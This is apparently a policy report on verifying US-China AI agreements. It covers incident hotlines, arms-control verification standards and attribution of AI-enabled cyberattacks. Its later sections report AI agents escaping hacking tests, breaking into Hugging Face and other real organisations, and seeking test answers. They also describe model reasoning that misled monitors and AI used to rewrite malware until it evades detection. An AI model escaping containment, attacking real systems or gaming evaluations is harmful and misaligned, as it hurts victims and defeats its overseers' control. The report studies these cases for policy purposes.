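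Nobody has said publicly which incidents the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026) pointed this out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* the day after the summit, and the question was still open two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what a state should do after an alert. It is also unclear whether the side that receives a question has to answer it.

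Private experts have more detailed ideas. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Its participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions, so they wrote a glossary (Brookings, 2025). They also discussed keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, a principle Biden and Xi endorsed in November 2024.

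Two participants published new proposals in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants red lines around nuclear command, protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals, none of which would establish a monitor.

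In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body in which officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would agree on definitions, exchange information, set rules for notifying each other and review incidents afterwards. Such a review could grow into a joint secretariat if each side brought logs that the other could examine. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea. A regular schedule helps, but it did not keep those meetings going when tension was high. China suspended them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

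### What a channel can carry

The usual model for the incident channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open in 1987. They exchange messages around the clock in fixed formats. Al-Sayed thinks a similar format would force governments to settle practical questions about AI incidents. But each nuclear centre reported on weapons its own government controlled, whereas an AI channel would often pass on what a company had told the government.

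The nuclear messages were also easier to check. From 1988 each side gave at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile launch, naming the date, the launch area and the target area. The other side could then use satellites and radars to check whether the missile flew as announced. Under New START, inspectors could compare notices about individual missiles with what they found at the base. The AI channel has no inspections, and satellites cannot observe a model running.

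Suppose A's power grid fails and B tells A that an AI agent accidentally escaped from a company's test. This might be true. OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health-statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. But B would say the same thing if its cyber command had ordered the attack and it wanted to delay A's response. A can check B's account only if B provides details to compare with A's own logs, such as the addresses the agent used, when it was active and the commands it sent, and even then B could carefully fabricate details that match.

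A communication channel also doesn't help if one side refuses to answer. In early February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined the call and later said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for it. China said the balloon was a civilian weather craft blown off course, while the United States called it a surveillance balloon. A call could have conveyed the Chinese explanation sooner, but American officials would still have relied on the wreckage and their own photographs of the equipment to assess it.

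Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, attributes such silences to China's chain of command. She says no Chinese official wants to speak to the Americans until the leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". The balloon drifted slowly enough to allow for that delay, but Sisson and Jiang worry about AI incidents in which a government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

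Some evidence is more encouraging. An analyst interviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology (2024) says China usually prefers private, direct contact when it is worried about escalation. China may therefore use an AI channel when it has something to explain, such as losing control of one of its own systems, and ignore the channel when the explanation would be embarrassing. The United States could do the same.

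Governments might be less likely to stay silent if a rule required only a minimal reply. In Jiang's hotline proposal, a government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The two governments could agree in advance that a duty officer must reply within, say, ten minutes, even if only to say that the operation is under investigation. The officer could then reply before the leadership had decided what happened.

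## How much certainty is enough, and how early it must come

A government that receives such a reply still has to decide whether to believe it. No monitoring system will remove all doubt, so negotiators have to settle how much is acceptable. The usual standard in arms control is adequate verification, which means being able to detect a militarily significant breach in time to respond.

The standard is associated with Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator. In the version Mittelsteadt quotes, the aim is to detect a significant violation early enough to "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". When senators were considering the INF Treaty, a senior CIA official gave them nearly the same definition in the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, and added that the ability to detect and respond also deters cheating.

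Under Nitze's test, verification can miss small breaches. A country with thousands of warheads gains little by hiding five more missiles, so the treaty would still serve its purpose if inspectors missed them. How quickly a breach must be detected depends on how quickly the other side can respond. A state that needs a year to build a countermeasure needs more warning than one that can respond in a week.

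Some critics want near-certainty instead, and others doubt that detection achieves much. The Heritage Foundation argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant and that detecting them was not enough, as Washington's quarrels over how to respond had shown. One of its examples was a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, which violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. American satellites found the radar in 1983, while it was under construction, but Moscow did not admit the violation until 1989, after six years of argument. The radar never came into operation, so the United States did deny the Soviet Union the benefit of the violation.

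The sceptics' premises suggest that near-certainty is unachievable for AI. They are a weaker objection to using Nitze's test, because a monitoring system could miss many small breaches and still pass it.

### Three inspections or seven

The longest argument over how much certainty is enough was about nuclear tests. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and designed a network of 170 monitoring posts. They expected it to detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, the force of 5,000 tonnes of TNT (Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). But a small underground explosion and a small earthquake can look alike on a seismograph, so the posts would record many events that nobody could identify, and inspectors would have to visit some of the sites.

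Later that year, data from American underground tests suggested that the problem was much worse than the Geneva scientists had thought. The analysis was wrong because US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Soviet delegates challenged the figures, and some of the Air Force's own scientists had doubts, but the work was so secret that a review didn't find the error until several years later.

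In 1959 Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation proposed a theory of how to hide an underground nuclear test. A bomb that explodes in a large enough cavity puts less pressure on the surrounding rock and so produces weaker seismic waves, an effect physicists call decoupling. President Eisenhower's science adviser told him that a cavity might in theory weaken the signal by a factor of 200, which would make a 100-kiloton explosion look like half a kiloton. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

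The physics of decoupling was sound, but the engineering was doubtful. A review panel estimated that hiding even 10 kilotons would take a cavity of about a million cubic metres, roughly a cube 100 metres on each side. The cheating state would have to dig it and dispose of the rock without attracting attention. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how each camp chose its assumptions. Opponents of a ban assumed the geology most favourable to a cheat and treated any chance of evasion as disqualifying, while supporters stressed how hard the digging would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. Politics also affected what Soviet scientists said. Harold Brown, an adviser to the American delegation, reported that they accepted decoupling in private and denied it in public.

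The two governments then haggled over how many inspections to allow each year. Early on, the United States wanted 20, a fifth of the unidentified events expected on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three in 1960. In November 1961 it withdrew that offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to a chronology in TIME. It again offered two or three at the end of 1962. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would not go above three.

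Simple probability shows how little either number had to do with certainty. If *N* events include *k* illegal tests and inspectors visit *n* events at random:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, so the fraction is the share of all possible selections that miss every illegal test. With 100 unidentified events a year:

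| Illegal tests | 3 inspections | 7 inspections | 20 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 7% | 20% |
| 5 | 14% | 31% | 68% |
| 10 | 27% | 53% | 90% |

Real inspectors would have done better than the formula suggests by choosing the most suspicious events. But the formula also assumes that an inspector who reaches the right place finds proof, which Brown thought very unlikely in 1959, so they might have done worse overall.

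Seismologists could estimate *N*, with a large error, but they could not determine what chance of detection a government should demand. That depends on how much a potential cheater fears being caught. With a 7 per cent chance of detection, cheating stops being worthwhile once the loss from exposure is about 13 times the gain from success, compared with about 32 times at a 3 per cent chance. A government that thought exposure would be a disaster might have complied under either quota.

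American officials disagreed about whether deterrence was enough. Acting Secretary of State Christian Herter said in 1959 that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". This alarmed the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, and conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad system. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought that having no treaty was more dangerous than having one.

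In 1963 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, outlined a possible compromise in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*. He noted that 38 per cent of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands, which had no important military installations. The United States could accept three inspections a year for the whole country if it got two more for the Kuriles alone. For every 100 earthquakes, two inspections would cover the 38 in the islands and three would cover the other 62, or about one in twenty in both places, the same rate as under a single quota of five. If the parties could also save up inspections over five years, with a yearly limit on their use, the United States could have made as many as seven in a single year.

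In July the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. The Senate approved it 80 to 19, and underground testing became routine. The treaty reduced fallout, but both countries could keep developing new warheads.

### A monitoring network without inspectors

Scientists kept working on the problem for years before governments were ready to negotiate again. From 1976, a Group of Scientific Experts met in Geneva and spent two decades developing methods for exchanging seismic data and testing them in worldwide trials. Much of this work went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the Geneva negotiations on the treaty ended in August 1996 without the required unanimity, so its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September.

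The treaty's monitoring network measures shock waves in the ground, oceans and air, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. By February 2026, 307 of its 337 planned facilities were certified. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests and can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). The 1958 scientists had hoped to detect explosions down to five kilotons, ten times that size. But North Korea announced its tests and did not try to disguise them, so this record is weaker evidence of how well the network would detect a test that a state tried to hide.

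The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that 188 states have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty is still not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, including the United States, China and Russia. Until they do, nobody can use its on-site inspections.

In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. A State Department official said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event that was probably an explosion, according to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna. Robert Floyd, who runs the treaty's organisation, first said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Floyd (2026) later added that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far too weak for anyone to establish their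 cause from its data alone.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an interview in which its ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's first statement to refute the charge. The statement does not refute it, because a network that identifies explosions above 500 tonnes cannot rule out a smaller one. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reported that satellite pictures didn't settle the matter either.

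The US government says China used decoupling, the method Latter described in 1959. On 30 September, American scientists set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect such tests better (The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026)). To apply Nitze's test, a government would also have to judge whether such a small explosion could give China a military advantage. If it did, a public accusation more than five years later came too late to prevent that advantage, though American intelligence may have known about the explosion sooner.

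Visits might clear up more than further analysis of the 2020 signals. Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their old test sites until the treaty takes effect. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was pressing China for such visits in October. Trump has also threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis", so an accusation that nobody has independently confirmed could help end a moratorium the United States has kept since 1992.

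### False alarms

A monitoring system for AI would face the same difficulty with ambiguous signals. Suppose it watches 1,000 data centres, of which 5 per cent are breaking a rule. It raises an alarm at 90 per cent of the violators, and wrongly at 5 per cent of the honest sites. That makes 45 correct alarms and about 48 false ones:

chance that an alarm means cheating = (0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 49%

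A government that punished every alarm would be wrong about half the time, even though its instruments seem very accurate. It could make the system less sensitive. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1 per cent and the detection rate to 70 per cent, alarms would be correct 79 per cent of the time, but 30 per cent of violators would go undetected instead of 10 per cent.

A second check works better. If another test with the original error rates also raises an alarm, the chance of cheating rises from 49 to 94 per cent. The two tests must be independent, because two estimates based on the same faulty power meter provide little more evidence than one. An alarm is therefore most useful as grounds for a closer look, and an agreement that provides for alarms but no follow-up inspection leaves governments unable to resolve their suspicions, as they are over Lop Nur.

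The result also depends on what a government believed beforehand. A government that thought cheating was happening at 1 per cent of sites would put the chance that an alarm is genuine at 15 per cent, while one that started from 20 per cent would put it at 82 per cent. The two could agree on how reliable every instrument is and still reach opposite conclusions. Courts have rules about how much proof they require, but each party to an arms-control treaty usually decides for itself how much is enough.

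The inspection formula shows that random visits are more likely to detect a forbidden training run if it is split among several data centres. Suppose inspectors visit 20 of 200 declared data centres at random and can recognise a forbidden run when they see one. They have a 10 per cent chance of finding a run at a single site. If the developer splits the run among ten sites to make it harder to spot by satellite, the chance that inspectors visit at least one of the ten rises to 66 per cent. The formula covers only declared sites, however, so these inspections would miss a run at a secret data centre.

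### Detecting an AI breach in time

Daley writes that a system which detects a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". The large run in the earlier example used 29,000 chips for 100 days. One visit a year on a random day would have a 27 per cent chance of falling within those 100 days. Visits every 90 days would always catch the run in progress, but possibly with only ten days left. With weekly records they could trust, inspectors would detect the run within a week and have at least 93 days to respond.

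Nuclear inspectors set their deadlines by how long a state would need to turn stolen material into a weapon, but a developer may be able to copy and use a finished AI model immediately. Daley therefore wants chips to report on their work during training and a quick procedure to be available for challenging suspicious activity. Under Daley's proposal, the parties would also agree in advance on consequences that increase in steps, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to the other side's markets.

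Weekly records would not be enough to police a ban on an autonomous mode for drones, because the owner can install the mode the day after an inspection. A state usually has to exceed a missile limit by many missiles before the violation matters militarily, and each one gives inspectors another chance to notice. A single software update, however, can take a state from full compliance to a significant breach. The continuous hash reports that Mittelsteadt proposes might reveal the change in time, but many drones could not send them in wartime.

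Governments can also meet Nitze's test by responding faster. A state that already has defences against autonomous drones loses less if its rival installs the forbidden mode. This is a good reason for the UN experts' draft to let states keep a few banned weapons for developing countermeasures.

For some cyber rules, early warning may be impossible. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day to take over the UK institute's test network, so a monthly review of logs would find such an attack long after it succeeded. Monitoring could still deter attackers if the victim could show who was responsible.

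Nobody has agreed on what a militarily significant breach would be for AI. For a compute threshold alone, according to Daley, negotiators would have to decide how large an undeclared run the verification system must detect, with what probability and how soon, and how to add up a run spread over several sites.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley's main claim is that solving one verification problem for AI can make another worse. His argument has four steps:

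1. A state fears that its rival will use monitoring data for spying, so it restricts the data.
2. With less data, the rival is less sure that the state is complying.
3. Officials, soldiers and legislators who must approve the agreement point to this doubt and demand a higher standard.
4. Meeting the higher standard takes more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Better AI tools speed up the cycle, because they improve both verification and spying.

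The test-ban talks support the first step. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Fear of exposing that weakness does not fully explain his stance on inspections, because his offer went from three inspections to none and back within about two years, while Soviet weakness hardly changed. Wiesner's plan also assumed that the Soviets feared inspection of particular places and might admit inspectors to remote islands.

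Restricted data left doubt, and still does at Lop Nur. But some of the worst doubt in 1959 came from American secrecy, which kept the people who could have corrected a mistaken earthquake count from seeing it. Doubt can also shrink without new access. In March 1963, The Harvard Crimson reported that advances in seismology made the demand for on-site inspections look unwarranted.

The third step fits the record least well. American officials concluded in 1958 that they would need more inspections, but their demand later fell from 20 to seven. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the American negotiator William Foster complained in January 1963 that the United States had halved its requirement while the Soviet Union had never accepted more than three. Doubt mainly gave arguments to people who already opposed a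 ban, such as Edward Teller, who ran a weapons laboratory and wanted to test small warheads. Their opposition still mattered, because a treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate and opposition from the military chiefs could have defeated it.

A higher standard of certainty requires more access only if the rule stays the same and remote instruments don't improve. In 1963 the test-ban negotiators changed the rule by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. An AI agreement could likewise cover only training runs so large that satellites and power records would reveal them. The drawback would be similar too, since developers could keep making progress with smaller runs, as states did with underground tests.

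This loop could plausibly cause talks to fail, but governments have escaped it before. Daley's claim that AI tools will speed it up is harder to assess because no rivals have yet tried to negotiate this kind of monitoring.

He proposes three ways to slow the loop. The first is filterability, his requirement that a monitoring system separate information about compliance from all other information. It can limit what leaks through the agreed channels, but not what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

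The second proposal is to test claims about evasion before they become slogans. Researchers would agree in advance on what a cheater could do, disclose who funded the work, have others repeat the tests, and publish the range of uncertainty. A panel with security clearances, or one that both sides trusted, would handle tests that might teach people how to cheat. It would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and their uncertainty. The mistaken earthquake count is good evidence for this proposal, because outside reviewers would probably have found the error sooner. But a panel helps only if both governments trust its members and how they describe their results. Opponents can also invent new methods of evasion faster than anyone can test them.

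Daley's third proposal is joint technical testing, modeled on the Group of Scientific Experts, before governments commit to negotiating positions. He admits that two decades would be too long for AI and suggests short cycles of experiments, perhaps starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Laboratories, chip makers and cloud companies would test what each monitoring method detects, what confidential information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

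Such work requires scientists who can safely share what they know. For nearly two years, China has held Youlin Chen, a Chinese-born American seismologist who published US-funded research on detecting North Korean nuclear tests, and Chen faces trial on spying charges, according to AsiaOne's *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests* (2026).

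## Attributing an AI-enabled cyber operation to a state

To attribute a cyber operation to a state, investigators have to determine which machines and code the intruder used, which people or AI system operated them, and whether international law makes that state responsible for what those operators did.

The evidence needed to attribute a cyber operation to a state is usually held by different parties. The victim has its own logs, copies of the intruder's code and the addresses of the servers the intruder came through. To identify the people responsible, investigators look for habits and mistakes, such as a reused nickname or working hours that fit one time zone, and they may need records from the companies that rented out the servers. Orders, payrolls and the destination of the stolen data would link those people to a state, but the accused government holds most of that evidence.

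*Stateless Attribution*, a RAND study (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), describes how a private company tried to answer all three questions. In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant linked thefts from at least 141 organisations to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. It published more than 3,000 technical indicators, such as domain names and server addresses, described the buildings where it thought the hackers worked, and identified three people. China's defence ministry replied that the report lacked technical proof and that hackers can steal internet addresses. Jeffrey Carr, who ran another American security firm, complained that Mandiant had not ruled out other culprits.

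Governments can sometimes get better evidence by spying on the suspects. In 2018 the Dutch press reported that Dutch intelligence had watched a Russian hacking group through a security camera in the hackers' building. Pictures of the people going in are much stronger evidence than a server address, but a government that publishes them loses access to the camera. Accusers therefore tend to publish their weaker evidence and ask others to trust them about the rest, as the United States and Britain did over Iraq's supposed uranium purchase.

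The usual legal rules come from articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, including its soldiers and spies, even when they exceed their orders. It is responsible for the conduct of private hackers only if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later adopts their conduct as its own. Supporting the hackers may not be enough to make the state responsible. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had armed, trained and financed rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for the rebels' abuses, because it had not controlled the operations in which the abuses occurred.

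Kuehn (2023) also includes political judgement in attribution, since a government that knows the culprit may still prefer not to name them. Davis and colleagues note that the US government had not publicly accused China of stealing tens of millions of American personnel records, although many people believed China was responsible.

### How AI changes the evidence

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, found attackers using its coding tool against about 30 companies and government agencies, a handful of which they breached. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Anthropic attributed the operation with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

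Anthropic published nothing that would let outsiders check the link to China. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted that the company had not explained how it identified the hackers. One security consultant, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, complained that Anthropic had not given defenders any technical indicators. China's foreign ministry objected to "accusations made without evidence". Mandiant had received a similar denial after publishing thousands of indicators, so more evidence would probably not have changed China's answer. But it would have let other governments and security firms judge the claim for themselves.

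But Anthropic had evidence that no victim could have collected. Its records showed that human operators approved the move from scouting a network to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of data to take. In the example of states A and B, similar records might show whether an officer had approved the attack.

AI makes investigators' work harder in other respects. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026, concludes that the sophistication of an attack is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. Investigators used to reason that only a state could afford a large team of skilled hackers, but a single person with an AI model can now run a campaign that once required such a team.

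Some invented numbers show how much investigators lose. Suppose states are behind one in five intrusions, and that 90 per cent of state operations look sophisticated but only 5 per cent of other operations do. The chance that a state is behind a sophisticated intrusion is then:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 82%

If AI makes 60 per cent of the other operations look sophisticated too, the chance falls to 27 per cent.

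Investigators also recognise groups by the code they reuse, which AI can rewrite. One Russian-speaking group in the 2026 report had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until it was no longer detected. Other attackers ran Claude with API keys (the codes that give paying customers access to a model) stolen from its customers, so their activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. A French-speaking activist did this for a month. An attacker who stole a ministry's key could make that ministry look responsible.

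AI-enabled operations still involve some people, and people make mistakes. Anthropic knew one of the Russian-speaking group's operators by a nickname. The group's methods and its Ukrainian and European targets were also consistent with earlier reports on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

In another case, Anthropic identified people behind an operation without settling whether a state was responsible. It traced the operation, which targeted roughly 50 organisations, to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, Hunan province. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group scouted foreign governments and collected material that matched the priorities of state intelligence, but all its hands-on intrusions were against targets inside China.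 The students might have been working for the state, hoping to sell to it or building a portfolio for job interviews. Under the 2001 articles, China would be responsible for the operation only if it had instructed, directed or controlled the group, or later adopted its work.

### An attack that no state ordered

In July 2026 an intruder broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack. The company analysed more than 17,000 logged events and reported the intrusion to the police, but it did not know which model the attacker had used. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. They had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and were looking for the answers. OpenAI later published the dates:

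| July 2026 | What happened | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents broke in | It detected the intrusion early that week | Nothing about the break-in |
| 16 | Hugging Face announced the attack | An AI agent did it, owner unknown | Still no link to its own agents |
| 19 | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems | Owner still unknown | Something was wrong internally |
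| 20 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | The same |
| 21 | OpenAI named itself publicly | The same | The same |

Suppose the victim had been a Chinese ministry. On 16 July the Chinese government would have known that an AI agent had taken thousands of actions in the ministry's network, using software that resembled security researchers' tools, but not whether a criminal, a government or a laboratory was behind them. If it had asked the US government, an honest official would have said that the US government did not know, and OpenAI could not have helped for another four days.

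Vectra AI's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* says the case was solved only because OpenAI came forward. The usual clues were scarce because no human hackers were reusing familiar methods and the agents' control servers kept moving between public services. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* adds that a victim may have to make legally important decisions before it learns what kind of attacker it faces. For a government, these might include whether to retaliate.

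OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations, the earliest in April. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but their test systems were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had reached two of the three victims by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

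The review also missed a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that it had found the incident and had then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. The developer had not known about the attack for about seven months. A government could therefore be wrong when it denies an operation, even if it does so in good faith and has its AI companies search their records.

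The United States is not legally responsible for either company's test merely because the company is American. A state may have a duty to stop people from using its territory to harm other states, but governments disagree about how far this duty applies to computer networks. In any case, it would be hard to say that the US government had failed to stop something that OpenAI itself had not noticed.

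A military AI agent that exceeds its orders is a different case. Suppose B's cyber command tells an AI agent to map A's power grid without disturbing it, and the agent shuts down a substation to get past an obstacle. If an officer had done this, B would be responsible despite the orders. The rules do not mention software, but some lawyers would treat a fully autonomous weapon as an agent of the state that fields it, much like a soldier. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* notes that scholars have paid relatively little attention to state responsibility for AI and that most of the debate concerns autonomous weapons.

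B might argue that it could not have expected the agent to do this. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes between factual causation, where the harm would not have happened without the state's conduct, and legal causation, which also depends on whether the harm was a direct and foreseeable result. After the incidents of 2026, a government would struggle to call such behaviour unforeseeable. On 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's monitoring flagged agents scanning its internal network, and its staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

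### Whether a developer's logs would settle the matter

A developer's logs can show which account used a model, what the user asked for, what the model did and when. An investigator could compare these logs with the victim's, event by event. If thousands of entries match, the developer's model almost certainly carried out the attack. Hashes of the logs, lodged with a neutral body beforehand, would rule out later changes.

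None of this helps if the attacker runs an open-weight model privately. Hugging Face used such a model for its own investigation because the safety filters on commercial models blocked requests that contained real attack code.

Logs are also better evidence of what a model did than of why. In July Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation, as the model's written reasoning stated. By September the company had concluded that this reasoning was biased and that Claude had disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic tested new monitoring tools on the most serious case, they also relied on the model's reasoning and wrongly treated the environment as simulated. Anthropic changed its explanation within two months even though it had complete records and no rival to hide them from.

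Even perfect logs would not rule out an order from a government. If an intelligence officer had called an OpenAI engineer and asked for the Hugging Face attack, the agents' logs would look much the same. Investigators would need to question the engineer and examine the company's messages, and a foreign government would want to do that itself.

The credibility of logs depends on who discloses them and what the discloser has to gain. OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face was embarrassing for OpenAI, and Hugging Face accepted it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that the two companies' first descriptions of the attack differed. OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's later technical report reconciled the two descriptions by explaining that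 its agents had used exposed credentials to upload the dataset. Rival governments might have treated the discrepancy as proof of a cover-up before anyone could explain it.

Both developers brought in outsiders. OpenAI worked with the security firm CrowdStrike and with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts and allowed its employees to share confidential information. These arrangements make the accounts more credible to an American reader but would reassure a Chinese official less, because all three outside organisations are American.

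### The 2015 pledge on commercial theft

Seeing whether attacks have become rarer can be easier than proving who carried out a particular one. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to help its companies compete. The pledge banned hacking for one purpose and provided for no inspections, so outsiders could check compliance only by watching for break-ins.

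The best-known public figures come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the security firm FireEye, which had bought Mandiant. FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of being based in China or working in China's interests. It counted 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, using Mandiant's investigations and data from its own security products. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives the monthly totals as more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. These totals include every break-in still under way, so a long one is counted in several months.

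The fall was more than 90 per cent, but the pledge cannot explain most of it, because FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. According to Lawfare, FireEye mainly credited Xi's reforms, which brought military and government hacking under tighter central control. Officers who had been stealing company secrets on the side may no longer have been free to do so.

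American pressure is another explanation. In an interview reported in NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*, FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, pointed to the embarrassment caused by the 2013 Mandiant report and to the 2014 indictment of five officers from the unit that the report exposed. He also said several factors contributed. The steepest fall came in the summer before the pledge. China may have been preparing for an agreement or just avoiding bad publicity before Xi's visit to Washington, and FireEye's figures don't show which.

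The fall may also have been smaller than it appeared. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* warned that Chinese hackers might have become harder to detect. A critic quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* thought FireEye's sample, which covered mainly the networks FireEye could see, was too small to establish a trend.

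A more basic problem is that FireEye counted break-ins, whereas the pledge banned only theft for commercial advantage and still allowed ordinary spying. CIO's *FireEye* reported that 13 of the 72 groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. Hackers who broke into a semiconductor company might have wanted its designs for a Chinese competitor, which would break the pledge, or for a military intelligence report, which would not. To tell the difference, an investigator would have to follow the stolen files into China and find out who used them.

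In December 2018 the United States charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with stealing business secrets, and said that China had broken its pledge. China denied it. The pledge's record suggests that outsiders can detect a large change in behaviour without inspectors, but may be unable to say what caused it or whether the remaining attacks are violations. Counting attacks would be harder today. FireEye could count those by 72 groups because it recognised their tools and habits, which AI now helps attackers change.

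### Proposals for a neutral investigator

Since neither the accuser nor the accused is likely to be believed, several organisations have proposed that a third party handle attribution. In 2014 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposed a multilateral council that would reach a consensus on which state was behind an illegal cyber campaign and run a formal process for settling the resulting dispute. Microsoft called in 2016 for an intergovernmental body modelled on the IAEA, according to CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution*. In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention".

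Microsoft then paid for the RAND study, in which Davis and colleagues instead wanted to exclude governments from the organisation. They argued that governments often base accusations on intelligence they will not publish, that they accuse each other for political purposes, and that they would steer the organisation away from cases that might expose their own hacking.

RAND's alternative was a consortium of 20 to 40 technical and policy experts from companies, universities and research organisations. It would investigate when a victim asked it to and cooperated. A team, often of fewer than ten people, would examine the technical evidence, and the other members would look for flaws in its conclusions. The consortium would publish its evidence and its level of confidence. Governments could volunteer information, but the experts would decide whether to use it. If they could not reach a conclusion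 without secret intelligence, they would say so.

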